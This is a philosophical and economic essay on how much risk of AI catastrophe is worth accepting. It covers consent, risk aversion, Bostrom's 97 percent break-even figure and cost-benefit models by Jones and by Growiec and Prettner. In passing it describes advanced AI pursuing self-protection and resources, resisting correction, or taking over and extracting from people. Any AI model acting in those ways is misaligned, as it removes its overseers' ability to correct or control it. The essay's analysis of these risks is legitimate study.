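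*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* rejects the comparison with a new drug, because a drug's harms stay local and AI's would be global. The difference is real, since a patient can refuse a drug and a regulator can withdraw it after the first deaths. But appealing to it shifts the argument from consistency to the lack of consent and the danger of losing everything.

The comparison is more persuasive about the burden of proof. A drug company has to show that its product is safe enough before selling it. Häggström wants AI developers to show in advance that the risk is small, and he thinks they have completely failed to do so. He compares them with the Manhattan Project. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, three physicists examined whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Their report, published the following year, called this very unlikely but added that further work was highly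 desirable. The test went ahead. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, called for further research, and released the model.

The argument that AI should be regulated like other industries therefore supports a licensing agency, such as the one Tegmark wants. Licensing would amount to a ban only while no company could qualify for a license.

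### Nobody asked

The taxi driver at least asks his passengers, whereas Häggström complains that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few or perhaps none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

In medicine, informed consent allows each patient to refuse. Häggström doesn't think this works for projects that affect everyone. If everyone had a veto, one person could block any large project, and technological progress would stop. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson points out that people can't opt out without a veto, so calling the arrangement informed consent would be misleading.

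Häggström asks instead for democratic consent, which would require elections fought largely over AI risk and voters who understand it. He thinks companies would need the public's permission even if nothing catastrophic happens, because AI is still likely to severely disrupt the labour market and transform society. His argument is therefore unusual in that it does not depend on the probability of extinction being above any particular level.

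The argument from consent depends on a moral difference between creating a danger and leaving one in place. Someone dying of a disease that AI might cure never consented to a ban either. If the two cases are morally alike, lack of consent counts equally against building AI and against stopping. Those who see a difference can fairly demand a halt until the public has decided. But if well-informed voters then accepted a 10 percent risk, this argument would give no reason to stop them.

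### Never stake everything

Suppose a casino offers an even-money bet on a coin that lands heads three times out of four. A gambler who stakes everything on heads, ten times in a row, has the highest expected wealth, nearly 58 times the starting sum. But only 5.6 percent of such gamblers win all ten tosses, and the rest lose everything. Under the Kelly rule, the gambler stakes half their money each time, because the fraction to bet is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. A gambler who does this and wins eight of the ten tosses ends up with about six times their starting money, and even one who loses all ten has a little left.

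People who apply this argument to AI accept that new technologies are usually good bets and that humanity should keep making such bets. They reject only those in which a single loss would leave humanity unable to recover.

The Kelly rule is itself an expected-value rule. It maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, which suits people who value a second million less than the first. If the values of the outcomes already take that into account, as B and V do in the break-even formula, the rule adds nothing. And since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, no prize can make up for even the smallest chance of ruin. Taken literally, this rules out every option if they all carry some risk of ruin, and even a world without AI could destroy itself in a war or a pandemic.

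The rule does highlight that risks add up when people repeat a gamble. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest risk of extinction from AI that a person would accept their "Faust parameter". His own is 2 percent, partly because he hopes AI will save humanity from other dangers. Such a limit has to cover the whole series of AI models, and Häggström warns against applying it to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 percent risk, extinction would be more likely than survival after 35 releases.

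### How far risk aversion goes

A more careful theory allows people to dislike risk but doesn't forbid them from taking it. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed this theory, called risk-weighted expected utility, in 2013. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022) explains it with a birdwatcher called Sheila. At one nature reserve she is certain to see 49 new species. At another she has a 50 percent chance of seeing 100 and a 50 percent chance of seeing none. Every new species gives her the same pleasure, so the second reserve has the higher expected value, 50 to 49, but choosing the first seems perfectly rational.

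In Buchak's theory, Sheila starts from the worst result she could get and adds the possible improvement, weighted by a function R of its probability:

value of a gamble = worse outcome + R(probability of the better outcome) × (better outcome − worse outcome).

If R leaves probabilities unchanged, the result is ordinary expected value. A cautious person's R makes them smaller, for instance by squaring them. Squaring turns Sheila's 50 percent into 25 percent, so the second reserve is worth only 25 species to her.

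Bostrom puts the average remaining life of people now alive at about 40 years and estimates that successful superintelligence could raise it to about 1,400. If catastrophe has probability p and is worth 0, building AI has a higher expected value than never building it as long as (1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, so the break-even risk is 97 percent. If people square the probability of success, the condition becomes (1 − p)² × 1,400 > 40. The chance of success must then be at least 16.9 percent, which lowers the break-even risk to 83 percent.

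Raising the probability to higher powers makes people more cautious still:

| Power | Certain number of species as good as a 90% chance of 100 | Break-even risk if success is worth 1,400 and life without AI 40 | Break-even risk if life without AI is 95% as good as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (expected value) | 90 | 97% | 5% |
| 2 | 81 | 83% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 59 | 51% | 1% |
| 34 | 3 | 10% | 0.15% |

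On Bostrom's figures, someone would refuse the gamble at a 10 percent risk of catastrophe only if they would rather see three species for certain than have a 90 percent chance of seeing 100, and hardly anyone is that cautious. Risk aversion matters much more for people who already think the benefits are modest. If their break-even risk is 5 percent, weighting the good outcome by the square of its probability lowers the break-even point to about 2.5 percent.

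Bostrom models caution differently, by giving extra years less value the more years a person already has. When this effect has the typical strength he takes from health economics research, the break-even risk in this example falls from 97 to 93 percent. Squaring the probability as well lowers it to 73 percent.

If the benefit of AI is very large, risk aversion alone can't justify a ban at a 1 or 10 percent chance of catastrophe. The case for a ban has to rest mostly on the values assigned to the outcomes, for instance on doubting that AI would give anybody 1,400 years of life.

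Caution may also favour ending humanity over preventing its extinction. Pettigrew imagines that humanity has a one in 100,000 chance of a billion happy years and a one in ten million chance of a billion miserable years, which would be as bad as the happy years would be good. By expected value, the happy future counts a hundred times as much. For someone who weighs outcomes by raising the probability of doing at least that well to the power of 1.5, the miserable future counts nearly five times as much as the happy one. This person should fund a peaceful end to humanity before funding efforts to prevent extinction. Pettigrew leaves open whether to accept that result or reject one of its assumptions. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* replies that a very cautious person might do better to work directly on the dangers humanity will face. Either way, risk aversion favours stopping AI only if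 the outcomes that AI makes more likely are the worst ones.

Buchak also says that when we choose for others without knowing their attitudes to risk, we should choose as the most cautious reasonable person would. This principle fits well with the worry about consent. Pettigrew describes eight climbers roped together, of whom five would go on to the summit and three would turn back. Their leader has no time to ask them, and Pettigrew thinks she should turn back. But he finds Buchak's principle too strict as it stands, since a government is allowed to build nuclear power stations even if some reasonable people think the dangers outweigh the benefits.

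*Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* argues that when a choice affects who will exist, there is no known way to combine people's attitudes to risk that also respects them in ordinary cases. This problem matters less for the eight billion people already alive. Even if all of them were cautious enough to use the fifth power, the break-even risk on Bostrom's figures would be 51 percent.

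### When the probability is close to one

Yudkowsky and Soares don't need any of these premises. On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under *Are you anti-technology?*, they support nuclear energy and medical trials that deliberately expose volunteers to disease. They would let informed customers risk their own lives on a mad invention. They also approve of London's coal burning, which gave bystanders lung cancer but helped industrialise the country and raise living standards, so they can't hold that nobody may ever endanger others without their consent.

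They treat superintelligence as a special case because they expect it to kill everyone. Häggström outlines the reasoning, some of which goes back to early work by Yudkowsky and Bostrom. A highly intelligent AI system can have almost any goal. Whatever its goal, protecting itself and acquiring resources will probably help it achieve that goal. Unless its makers manage to give it goals that fit human values, it may put its own goals before human welfare.

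As Bostrom describes their proposal, nations would enforce a worldwide treaty, with no end date, banning advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. But they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, and suggest creating genetically engineered geniuses to help humanity through the transition.

Even on Bostrom's figures, never building AI is the better choice at a 99 percent risk of catastrophe, because a 1 percent chance of 1,400 years of life is worth 14 years and people already have 40. At a 95 percent risk, building is better, because a 5 percent chance is worth 70 years. Someone who accepts those figures, and has to choose between building now and never building, would need to be more than 97 percent sure of catastrophe to support the ban. If success would only raise the 40 years to 60, a risk above 33 percent would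 be enough to support it.

Anyone who supports the ban because they think doom is nearly certain has to reconsider if their estimate falls. If progress in alignment lowered it from 99 to 10 percent, they could go on supporting the same ban only if they accepted one of the other arguments or came to expect much less benefit from AI.

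## The view that even a high probability can be worth accepting

Yudkowsky and Soares called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. Most people who ever lived are already dead, and the rest can expect to die within a few decades. He thinks superintelligence could change that by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

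Bostrom compares building AI to bypass surgery for a patient dying of advanced heart disease. The operation is dangerous, but without it the patient can expect to live a few more months, with a small but growing risk of dying each day. Bostrom prefers this comparison to the one critics of AI often make with Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks a long life for almost nothing.

In his view, therefore, a world without superintelligence is not a safe alternative. In such a world 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year, and wars, pandemics and dangerous technologies other than AI could kill many more.

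### Where the 97 percent comes from

Bostrom's simplest model has only two options, launching superintelligence now or never launching it. In the model, a catastrophe kills everyone at once. He compares the options by the average remaining life expectancy of people now alive.

He puts remaining life expectancy without superintelligence at 40 years, which is the rounded difference between worldwide life expectancy at birth, about 73, and the median age, a little over 30. The figure of 1,400 years comes from death rates among healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, who have roughly a 0.07 percent chance of dying each year. Someone whose risk stayed at that level would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400.

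Most deaths at that age have external causes, such as accidents. Bostrom calls the figure conservative because superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths too. But he told a reader of his paper that he had picked the figure somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate the point.

Since 40/1,400 is 2.9 percent, the break-even risk is 97 percent. The general formula also allows for a change in the quality of life. Let m0 be the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence and m1 the yearly chance after a successful launch. Let q0 and q1 be the value of a year of life in each case. Launching is better when

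p < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0).

This is the break-even formula 1 − B/V, with B and V measured in years of life adjusted for quality.

People may also care less about years that are further away. Bostrom's medium discount rate is 3 percent a year, at which a year of life half a century from now counts for less than a quarter as much as this year. The undiscounted figures below are his, and the discounted ones follow from his formulas:

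| Remaining life after a successful launch | Quality of life compared with today | Break-even risk | Break-even risk with a 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | the same | 97.1% | 44% |
| 1,400 years | twice as good | 98.6% | 72% |
| 1,400 years | ten times as good | 99.7% | 94% |
| 60 years | the same | 33.3% | 15% |
| 60 years | twice as good | 66.7% | 58% |
| 60 years | ten times as good | 93.3% | 92% |

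The 60-year rows apply if ageing itself proves too hard to stop. Even their lowest figure, 15 percent, is higher than many stated estimates. These include Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" if his estimate is close to 10.

Discounting makes the exact length of life after AI much less important. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, increasing it from 1,400 years to a billion raises the break-even risk only from 44 to 45 percent. Readers who find 1,400 years absurd can therefore assume a much shorter life and still get a high break-even risk.

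Quality of life matters more for people who discount the future, because the improvement would begin soon after the launch. If life would be twice as good, the break-even risk never falls below 50 percent, however little someone cares about the distant future. Someone who doubts both the extra centuries and the better life has no such reason to accept a large risk.

### What Bostrom leaves out

Bostrom takes the person-affecting view throughout. He sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as aliens, infinite ethics, the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation. He considers these relevant and important, but thinks they would obscure simpler points.

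In a note above the version he posted on the forum LessWrong, he says he had planned to cover the impersonal view too, but the text was already too long. He told critics there that he wouldn't call the person-affecting view correct, but that it might be one bloc in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which rival moral theories share power. He also thought it could be highly misleading to say that his simple model makes a 97 percent risk acceptable, since the model shows only that life expectancy rises at any risk up to that level.

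In his richer models, people can choose when to launch. He summarizes the results as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning fast progress followed by a possible short pause before full deployment. He warns, however, that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause". If anyone criticizes the conclusions as reckless, Bostrom can answer that he only worked out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks a researcher is also responsible for what he chooses to publish first, especially if he believes superintelligence could arrive before he gets to the rest.

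The complaint has some basis in Bostrom's wording, though philosophers often work out what follows from a view they don't hold, and he had already written several papers from the impersonal perspective. In the paper's conclusion, he calls surgery the appropriate analogy for superintelligence without adding "if only existing people count". He also writes in the working paper that it is "clear" that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon, whereas the same sentence in the forum version has "plausible".

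### Doubts about the numbers

The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on the inputs. Surviving the launch may not bring long life. Suppose that AI, if it doesn't kill everyone, has a one in ten chance of ending ageing and otherwise leaves life as it is. Life expectancy after a successful launch is then 176 years, and the break-even risk is 77 percent. If the chance of ending ageing is one in a hundred, the break-even risk falls to 25 percent.

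The treatment also might not reach everybody. One reader of Bostrom's paper imagines that only 3,000 billionaires live for 1,400 years. In that case the average gain per person is about four and a half hours, and the break-even risk is roughly one in 78,000. Bostrom discusses how the interests of the old and the young differ, but not who would control the benefits. People who expect a small elite to keep the benefits can accept all his reasoning and still oppose building AI at a 1 percent risk.

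Medicine might also extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing, or even good evidence that one was coming, could justify waiting much longer. A critic in the forum discussion complains that Bostrom models progress in AI safety in great detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is.

The omission matters because the break-even risk would fall from 97 to 73 percent if people now alive had a 25 percent chance of reaching 1,400 years by other means, and to just under 10 percent if they had a 90 percent chance. Bostrom replied that longevity medicine has made slow progress so far. Other readers suggested cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom thought there was a fair chance that today's methods already preserve people well enough, but pointed out that hardly anyone uses them.

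Finally, a catastrophe could be worse than death. Another commenter fears that a few powerful people will align AI to themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's model gives catastrophe a value of zero. If catastrophe were instead as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the break-even risk would be 49 percent. Zero could also be too low, since misaligned AI might take over and let people live. Bostrom therefore suggests that people could rationally accept an even higher probability of misaligned superintelligence than of extinction.

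### Killing 97 percent of people

Other critics would reject the conclusion whatever the numbers were, because they don't think average life expectancy is the right thing to maximise.

Bostrom explains in a footnote that p(doom) can also stand for the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. A commenter used this to construct a deal in which 97 percent of people certainly die and the remaining 3 percent live for 1,400 years. The average is 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, more than the present 40. The standard that favours launching at a 97 percent risk of extinction therefore also favours this deal, which nearly everyone would find monstrous.

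The commenter goes further and argues that for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, the original gamble is worse than the massacre. The massacre leaves about 240 million survivors who can have children, whereas the gamble will probably leave nobody.

Bostrom answered that killing people may differ morally from letting technology progress, even if the results are the same. The massacre would also make people's lives extremely unequal, which some people consider bad in itself. This inequality doesn't arise if everyone dies or everyone survives.

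His first distinction helps a government that declines to ban AI more than it helps a company that launches it, because the company isn't merely letting something happen. The second distinction is a reason to prefer the gamble, but it's hard to see how equality makes the death of everyone so much better than the death of almost everyone.

The objection applies equally to risks lower than 97 percent. At a risk of 10 percent, the parallel deal kills 800 million people so that the other 7.2 billion can live for 1,400 years. Many people who would reject this deal might still accept a 10 percent risk for everyone, but they need a reason other than the average length of life. Equal chances alone can't be that reason, because the commenter's deal chooses its victims by lottery and so also gives everyone the same chance.

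### What people want

Häggström objects that Bostrom measures well-being and mostly ignores what people prefer. Suppose someone asked ordinary people what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks they would dismiss the question as crazy rather than answer 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent.

He cites no survey, but a commenter on Bostrom's paper similarly observes that societies give extreme longevity almost no priority. Some people also believe that a life of about seventy years is complete and that more years would add little.

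Bostrom suspects that this belief comes from the illness and loneliness that often accompany old age. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. The people who made decisions for them underestimated how much they wanted to live. The study is decent evidence that old people value their remaining months, but it can't show how much anyone would value life after 400 years.

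If people opposed the gamble even after reflection, a defender of Bostrom's calculation could say that they misunderstand their own interests. Häggström calls this paternalism and renews his call for democratic consent, this time from a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent, although he compares the gamble to surgery, which normally requires the patient's consent. When the researcher Jan Kulveit raised this point, Bostrom replied that analysing the trade-offs can inform a decision regardless of who ought to make it.

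### Children and the survival of the world

Kulveit also objected that people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. Bostrom accepts that caring about children favours caution, because they have more years to lose. But people also love their parents and grandparents, who may die before AI can help them, and he thinks the two effects roughly cancel out.

Age makes little difference to the break-even risk if success would give people 1,400 years to live. The break-even risk is then 95 percent for a child with 65 years left and 99 percent for an old person with eight. If AI would add only 20 years to each life, the break-even risk falls to 24 percent for the child and 71 percent for the old person. In that case, a grandparent who thinks mainly of a grandchild should be much more cautious than one who thinks mainly of their own life.

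The wish for the world to continue is harder to fit in. Suppose someone values humanity's survival as much as w extra years of their own life, and expects humanity to survive unless AI destroys it. Life without AI is then worth 40 + w to them and a successful launch 1,400 + w, so their break-even risk is

1,360/(1,400 + w).

Someone who values humanity's survival as much as their own remaining 40 years still has a break-even risk of 94 percent. That risk falls to 10 percent only if they value humanity's survival at 12,200 years, about 300 times the life they have left. Someone who expects only 20 extra years from AI reaches 10 percent by valuing humanity's survival at 140 years. A moderate concern for the future therefore lowers the break-even risk much less for people who expect enormous benefits from AI than for everyone else.

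Readers of the paper disagreed about how strong this concern is. One pointed to falling birth rates, to politics that deals mostly with the living, and to a survey in which participants didn't find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way, as signs that it is weak. Another expected that practically any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until death, even though no living person would die earlier.

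One commenter tested how concern for future generations changes the best delay in the model in which people choose when to launch. With an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay for purely self-interested people is eight months. If they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations, the best delay is 11 years.

On the impersonal view, humanity's survival could be worth far more than 12,200 years to each person, but the acceptable risk would still be above zero. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity, and thought selfish actors should be willing to accept higher risks.

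### The case for going faster

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026) thinks society should speed up AI, mainly because it could benefit people alive today through faster medical progress, higher incomes and new products.

Barnett gives two reasons for not basing the decision on the distant future. First, nobody can predict it. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do in twenty years, and few people would support a disastrous war because of its supposed benefits over the next billion years. Second, an AI catastrophe differs from an asteroid impact, which could leave a lifeless planet. AI systems that killed everyone would presumably survive and build a civilisation of their own. Barnett calls this an absolute disaster for eight billion people, but he doesn't think it would destroy all the universe's future value.

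The eight billion people therefore count on both sides of the comparison. Barnett adds that any AI that could kill everyone could also help them enormously. If it could invent the molecular machines in Yudkowsky's extinction scenario, it could use the same technology to cure ageing.

He would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one. Both choices fit the rule of one percentage point a year. By refusing the ten-year delay, he accepts an extra percentage point of extinction risk to get AI a decade sooner. He estimates that nearly a billion people would die of disease and ageing during that decade. At today's death rate, about 620 million people would die from all causes, but he could reach the same verdict with the lower figure.

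The argument about unpredictability is weaker for extinction than for housing. Nobody knows what France will be like in 500 years, but if everyone dies this century, we can predict that no French people will be alive then. The argument about AI successors also assumes that their civilisation would be about as valuable as ours. Barnett rejects the idea that only biological minds can matter morally, but a successor could be conscious and still have goals that most people would find worthless or cruel.

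Even someone who accepts all of this could support a pause if the risk were high and waiting lowered it quickly. Barnett thinks that extinction from AI is very unlikely and that waiting would not lower the risk quickly. He argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, found the problems and fixed them, and that stopping AI development would interrupt this process.

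The historical examples are good evidence about failures that people survive, but much weaker evidence about a failure that kills everyone the first time. An airline can learn from a crash because most passengers are on other planes. One of Barnett's readers also asked why a society that needs time to adapt should want AI to arrive faster than it already does. Learning from use is a reason to keep releasing AI systems, but it could equally favour releasing them more slowly.

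So Barnett and Bostrom reach similar-sounding conclusions from different beliefs. Barnett relies on a low estimate of the risk. If he came to believe that the risk was 50 percent and that a year of research would halve it, his own rule would require him to wait. Bostrom's simplest model would allow a launch at a 50 percent risk, but only because it leaves out the option of waiting.

### Aaronson's two numbers

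People with a low break-even risk, such as Aaronson, can also favour building AI. In 2023, while working on safety at OpenAI, he said his Faust parameter, the risk he might accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions, was 2 percent. If catastrophe is worth zero, he must value a world that never learns those answers 98 percent as much as one that does.

Some readers thought Aaronson had estimated the danger from AI at 2 percent, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked him why he put it so low. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson pointed out that he had never given such an estimate. He then gave one, which was also about 2 percent.

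The estimate is the probability that the race to build generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, will play a central causal role in human extinction. It doesn't include every disaster involving AI. Aaronson thought that nuclear war, climate change and other dangers made an existential catastrophe within a century much more likely than 2 percent even before AI. He also expected any future catastrophe to be connected to AI in some way, because people will use AI for everything.

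Aaronson gave a similar, or maybe higher, probability to the AI race playing a central role in saving humanity. If the two probabilities are equal, building AI leaves the total risk of extinction about the same, and its other benefits come at no extra risk. This explains how he could accept so little risk and still favour proceeding "with extreme caution". One reader asked how extreme caution differs from ordinary caution, a distinction that matters a good deal for turning his answer into a policy.

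Suppose he came to think that AI had a 10 percent chance of causing extinction and still only a 2 percent chance of preventing it. AI would then add about eight percentage points of risk, four times what he said he would accept for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He should then want the research to stop, unless he valued AI's other benefits much more than those answers. Someone who accepted Bostrom's 1,400 years and cared only about people now alive would still prefer building AI to never building it.

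## What cost-benefit models say about acceptable risk and spending

Aaronson set his limit of 2 percent by asking himself what he could accept, and Bostrom calculated his by counting years of life. Economists start from what people pay to avoid everyday dangers. They use those amounts to calculate the highest risk worth accepting for the benefits of AI and how much to spend on reducing that risk.

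The basic price in cost-benefit models is the value of a statistical life. Suppose 100,000 people each face a one in 100,000 chance of dying, and each would pay $100 to eliminate that risk. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. US government agencies use about this figure to decide which safety rules are worth their cost. It measures what people pay to avoid small risks, not what they would accept in exchange for certain death.

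### How long to run a dangerous machine

The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied this kind of evidence to AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), which *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024, a planner who cares equally about everyone decides how long to run a risky AI. Each year the AI runs, it raises everyone's consumption (their spending on goods and services) by 10 percent and has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Switching it off ends both the growth and the danger. Jones calls his values for the risk "completely made up".

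He puts a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, or six times the $40,000 that the average American consumes in a year. One more year of AI therefore costs people a 1 percent chance of losing something worth six times their consumption, which is a loss of 6 percent of consumption. They gain 10 percent, so the planner runs the AI. But people who grow richer care less about extra money and would pay more to stay alive. The planner should stop when

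value of a year of life / yearly consumption = growth rate / hazard.

Here the right-hand side is 10, so the AI runs until a year of life is worth ten times consumption instead of six.

How soon that happens depends on how fast the value of extra money falls as people consume more. Economists measure this by relative risk aversion, or the curvature of utility. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them at a curvature of 1, and cuts it to a quarter at a curvature of 2.

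With a curvature of 1, the planner runs the AI for 40 years. Survivors are then 55 times as rich, and the chance of extinction by that point is about one in three. With a curvature of 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer and the total risk has reached 4 percent. If the hazard is 2 percent a year instead of 1, the planner never switches the AI on at either curvature, because each year of running it would cost the equivalent of 12 percent of consumption and add only 10 percent.

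Jones points out that poorer people should be more willing to gamble. By his formula, with a hazard of 2 percent a year and a curvature of 2, the average American should want the AI off, while someone who consumes half as much should want it to run for about five years, at a 10 percent risk of extinction.

The first model leaves out the growth the economy would have without AI. A forum post, *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, adds ordinary growth of 2 percent a year. The best length of time to run AI then falls from 37 to 15 years in one case and to zero in another.

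### More money or more years

A small example shows what curvature does. Suppose AI will either kill everyone at once or make everyone ten times as rich for the rest of their lives. Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's, and let a year of life today be worth six times a year's consumption, as in Jones's model. The value of a year of life is then

6 + ln c at a curvature of 1, and 7 − 1/c at a curvature of 2.

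Both formulas give 6 for life today. For life at ten times today's consumption, the first gives 8.3 and the second 6.9. The break-even risk, 1 − B/V, is therefore 1 − 6/8.3, or 28 percent, in the first case and 1 − 6/6.9, or 13 percent, in the second. Other gains give these break-even risks:

| What success brings | Curvature 0.5 | Curvature 1 | Curvature 2 | Curvature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice today's consumption | 12% | 10% | 8% | 6% |
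| Ten times today's consumption | 42% | 28% | 13% | 8% |
| A thousand times today's consumption | 91% | 54% | 14% | 8% |
| Today's consumption, but twice as many years of life | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

At a curvature of 2, the value of a year of life never exceeds 7, so even infinite wealth would justify a risk of at most one in seven. At a curvature of 1 or less, that value has no ceiling, so a large enough fortune can justify any risk short of certain death.

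Curvature makes no difference to the last row, because a second lifetime is worth as much as the first. Jones says longer life and extinction are "in the same units".

He shows the effect in a more detailed model, in which people either adopt AI permanently or never adopt it, and face the whole risk at the start if they do. The economy grows by 2 percent a year without AI and by 10 percent with it. At a curvature of 2, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9 percent if AI only makes people richer. It rises to 29 percent if AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. At a curvature of 3, the same change raises the limit from 1.9 to 26.5 percent. Near a curvature of 1, it raises the limit from 35 to 57 percent.

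Most of this increase comes from the discount rate. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) calls human mortality a key justification for discounting, since people may not live to enjoy later benefits. Jones's planner discounts the future by 1 percent a year because people die, and by another 1 percent for other reasons. Halving the death rate lowers the total from 2 to 1.5 percent, which makes a steady yearly benefit worth a third more. That gain justifies a 25 percent risk even if nobody becomes richer. Bostrom's 97 percent comes from the same effect, with lives 35 times as long.

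### A limit of 0.28 percent

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a far stricter result in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), which considers AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. They expect such AI to bring explosive growth only if it also takes over the important decisions, because human decision-makers would slow everything down. Their main case assumes a curvature of 1.5, a discount rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent a year after the takeover, compared with 1.75 percent without it. On these assumptions, developing such AI is worthwhile only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28 percent.

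They also calculate limits for dangers that arrive later:

- If AI is certain to cause extinction at a known date, the date must be at least 196 years after the takeover.
- If there is a 0.003 percent risk of immediate extinction, and the AI may also resist correction and cause extinction after 50 years, the chance of the later disaster must be below 1.2 percent.
- If the hazard keeps rising as people grow richer, no one should develop the AI.

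The first two limits are equivalent to the 0.28 percent figure. At a discount rate of 3 percent, everything after the 196th year is worth about 0.28 percent of the whole future. Everything after the fiftieth year is worth 22 percent, so a 1.2 percent chance of losing it is about as bad as a 0.28 percent chance of losing everything.

With the other assumptions unchanged, the limit on acceptable risk falls from 45 percent at a curvature of 1 to about one in 87,000 at a curvature of 2. At a curvature of 0.7, any risk short of certainty is acceptable.

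This paper's results are stricter than Jones's partly because it places a higher value on being alive today. Curvature alone can't explain the gap, since 0.28 percent at a curvature of 1.5 is much stricter than his 4.9 percent at 2. Growiec and Prettner assume that life at the subsistence level is worth no more than death, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that level. Subsistence would then be one dollar a year for someone who consumes $47,000. People that far above subsistence would gain very little from more wealth compared with what they would lose in extinction. A year of life is worth about 430 times a year's consumption in this model, against six times in Jones's. At the $40,000 a year that Jones uses, a year of life would be worth $17 million, more than US agencies assign to a whole life.

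Replacing their assumptions with Jones's one at a time, and keeping each change, gives these limits:

| Change | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Growiec and Prettner's main case | 0.28% |
| A year of life is worth 6 times yearly consumption, not 430 | 16% |
| AI raises growth from 2% to 10%, not from 1.75% to 30% | 10% |
| The discount rate is 2%, not 3% | 10% |
| Curvature is 2, not 1.5 (Jones's case without longer lives) | 4.9% |
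| AI also halves the death rate | 29% |

The first change alone multiplies the limit by more than 50. For someone who shares Growiec and Prettner's views on curvature, discounting and growth, 16 percent is a better estimate than 0.28 percent, because Jones's figure is based on what people pay to avoid danger and the other is based on an implausibly low subsistence level.

The right curvature is harder to settle. Growiec and Prettner cite studies of individual behaviour that mostly put it above 1. But Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* estimates it at 0.3 to 0.8, based on how the value of a statistical life changes with income. At those values, enough wealth would justify almost any risk of extinction. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer values above 1, which may be sensible but means choosing the curvature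 partly by whether one likes the result.

Caring more about the future can make people more or less cautious. When Growiec and Prettner lower the discount rate from 3 to 0.2 percent, the limit on acceptable risk falls from 0.28 to 0.08 percent at a curvature of 1.5, but rises from 45 to 88 percent at a curvature of 1. At a curvature of 1.5, the value of wealth has a ceiling. Ordinary growth will eventually bring people close to it, so a patient planner has little reason to gamble on getting there sooner. At a curvature of 1 there is no ceiling, so AI keeps adding value forever, and a patient planner will accept more risk to get it.

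Longer lives can raise the acceptable risk. In Jones's model, even a planner with a curvature of 3 would accept a 91 percent risk in exchange for infinite wealth and a halved death rate, if the planner discounts the future very little. Part of the reason is that the birth rate stays the same while deaths fall, so the population keeps growing and the planner counts the additional people. Jones also gives a simpler case in which the number of births each year is fixed. Doubling everyone's lifespan then doubles the population, and a planner who adds up everyone's welfare would accept a 50 percent risk.

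All these limits apply to extinction, which misaligned AI might not cause. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, complains that economists take the harm from misaligned AI for granted. He argues that a patient AI with power over people could gain more by taking a share of what they produce each year than by destroying them. If he is right, someone could expect AI to be misaligned and still estimate that the risk of extinction is below their limit.

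### Paying for safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people will build AI and asks how much they should pay to make it safer. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States (about $86,000). If the danger lies within the next two decades, people could spread the payment over 20 years at $5,000 a year, or roughly 5 percent of GDP. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

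Jones compares this with the response to Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP through reduced economic activity because of a disease with a death rate of about 0.3 percent. This shows that people will make sacrifices of this size to avoid dying, though Jones admits that 4 percent was not clearly the right amount. Lashkari objects that Covid had identifiable victims and countermeasures with well-defined costs, while the danger from AI and the remedies for it are less clear.

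Spending may remove only part of the risk, so Jones adds two assumptions. In his main case, spending could remove at most half of the 1 percent risk. He also sets the effectiveness of spending, the share of that removable half that a full year's GDP would eliminate, at 50 percent. Spending one year's GDP would thus lower the risk from 1 to 0.75 percent, and spending a second year's GDP would lower it to about 0.63 percent.

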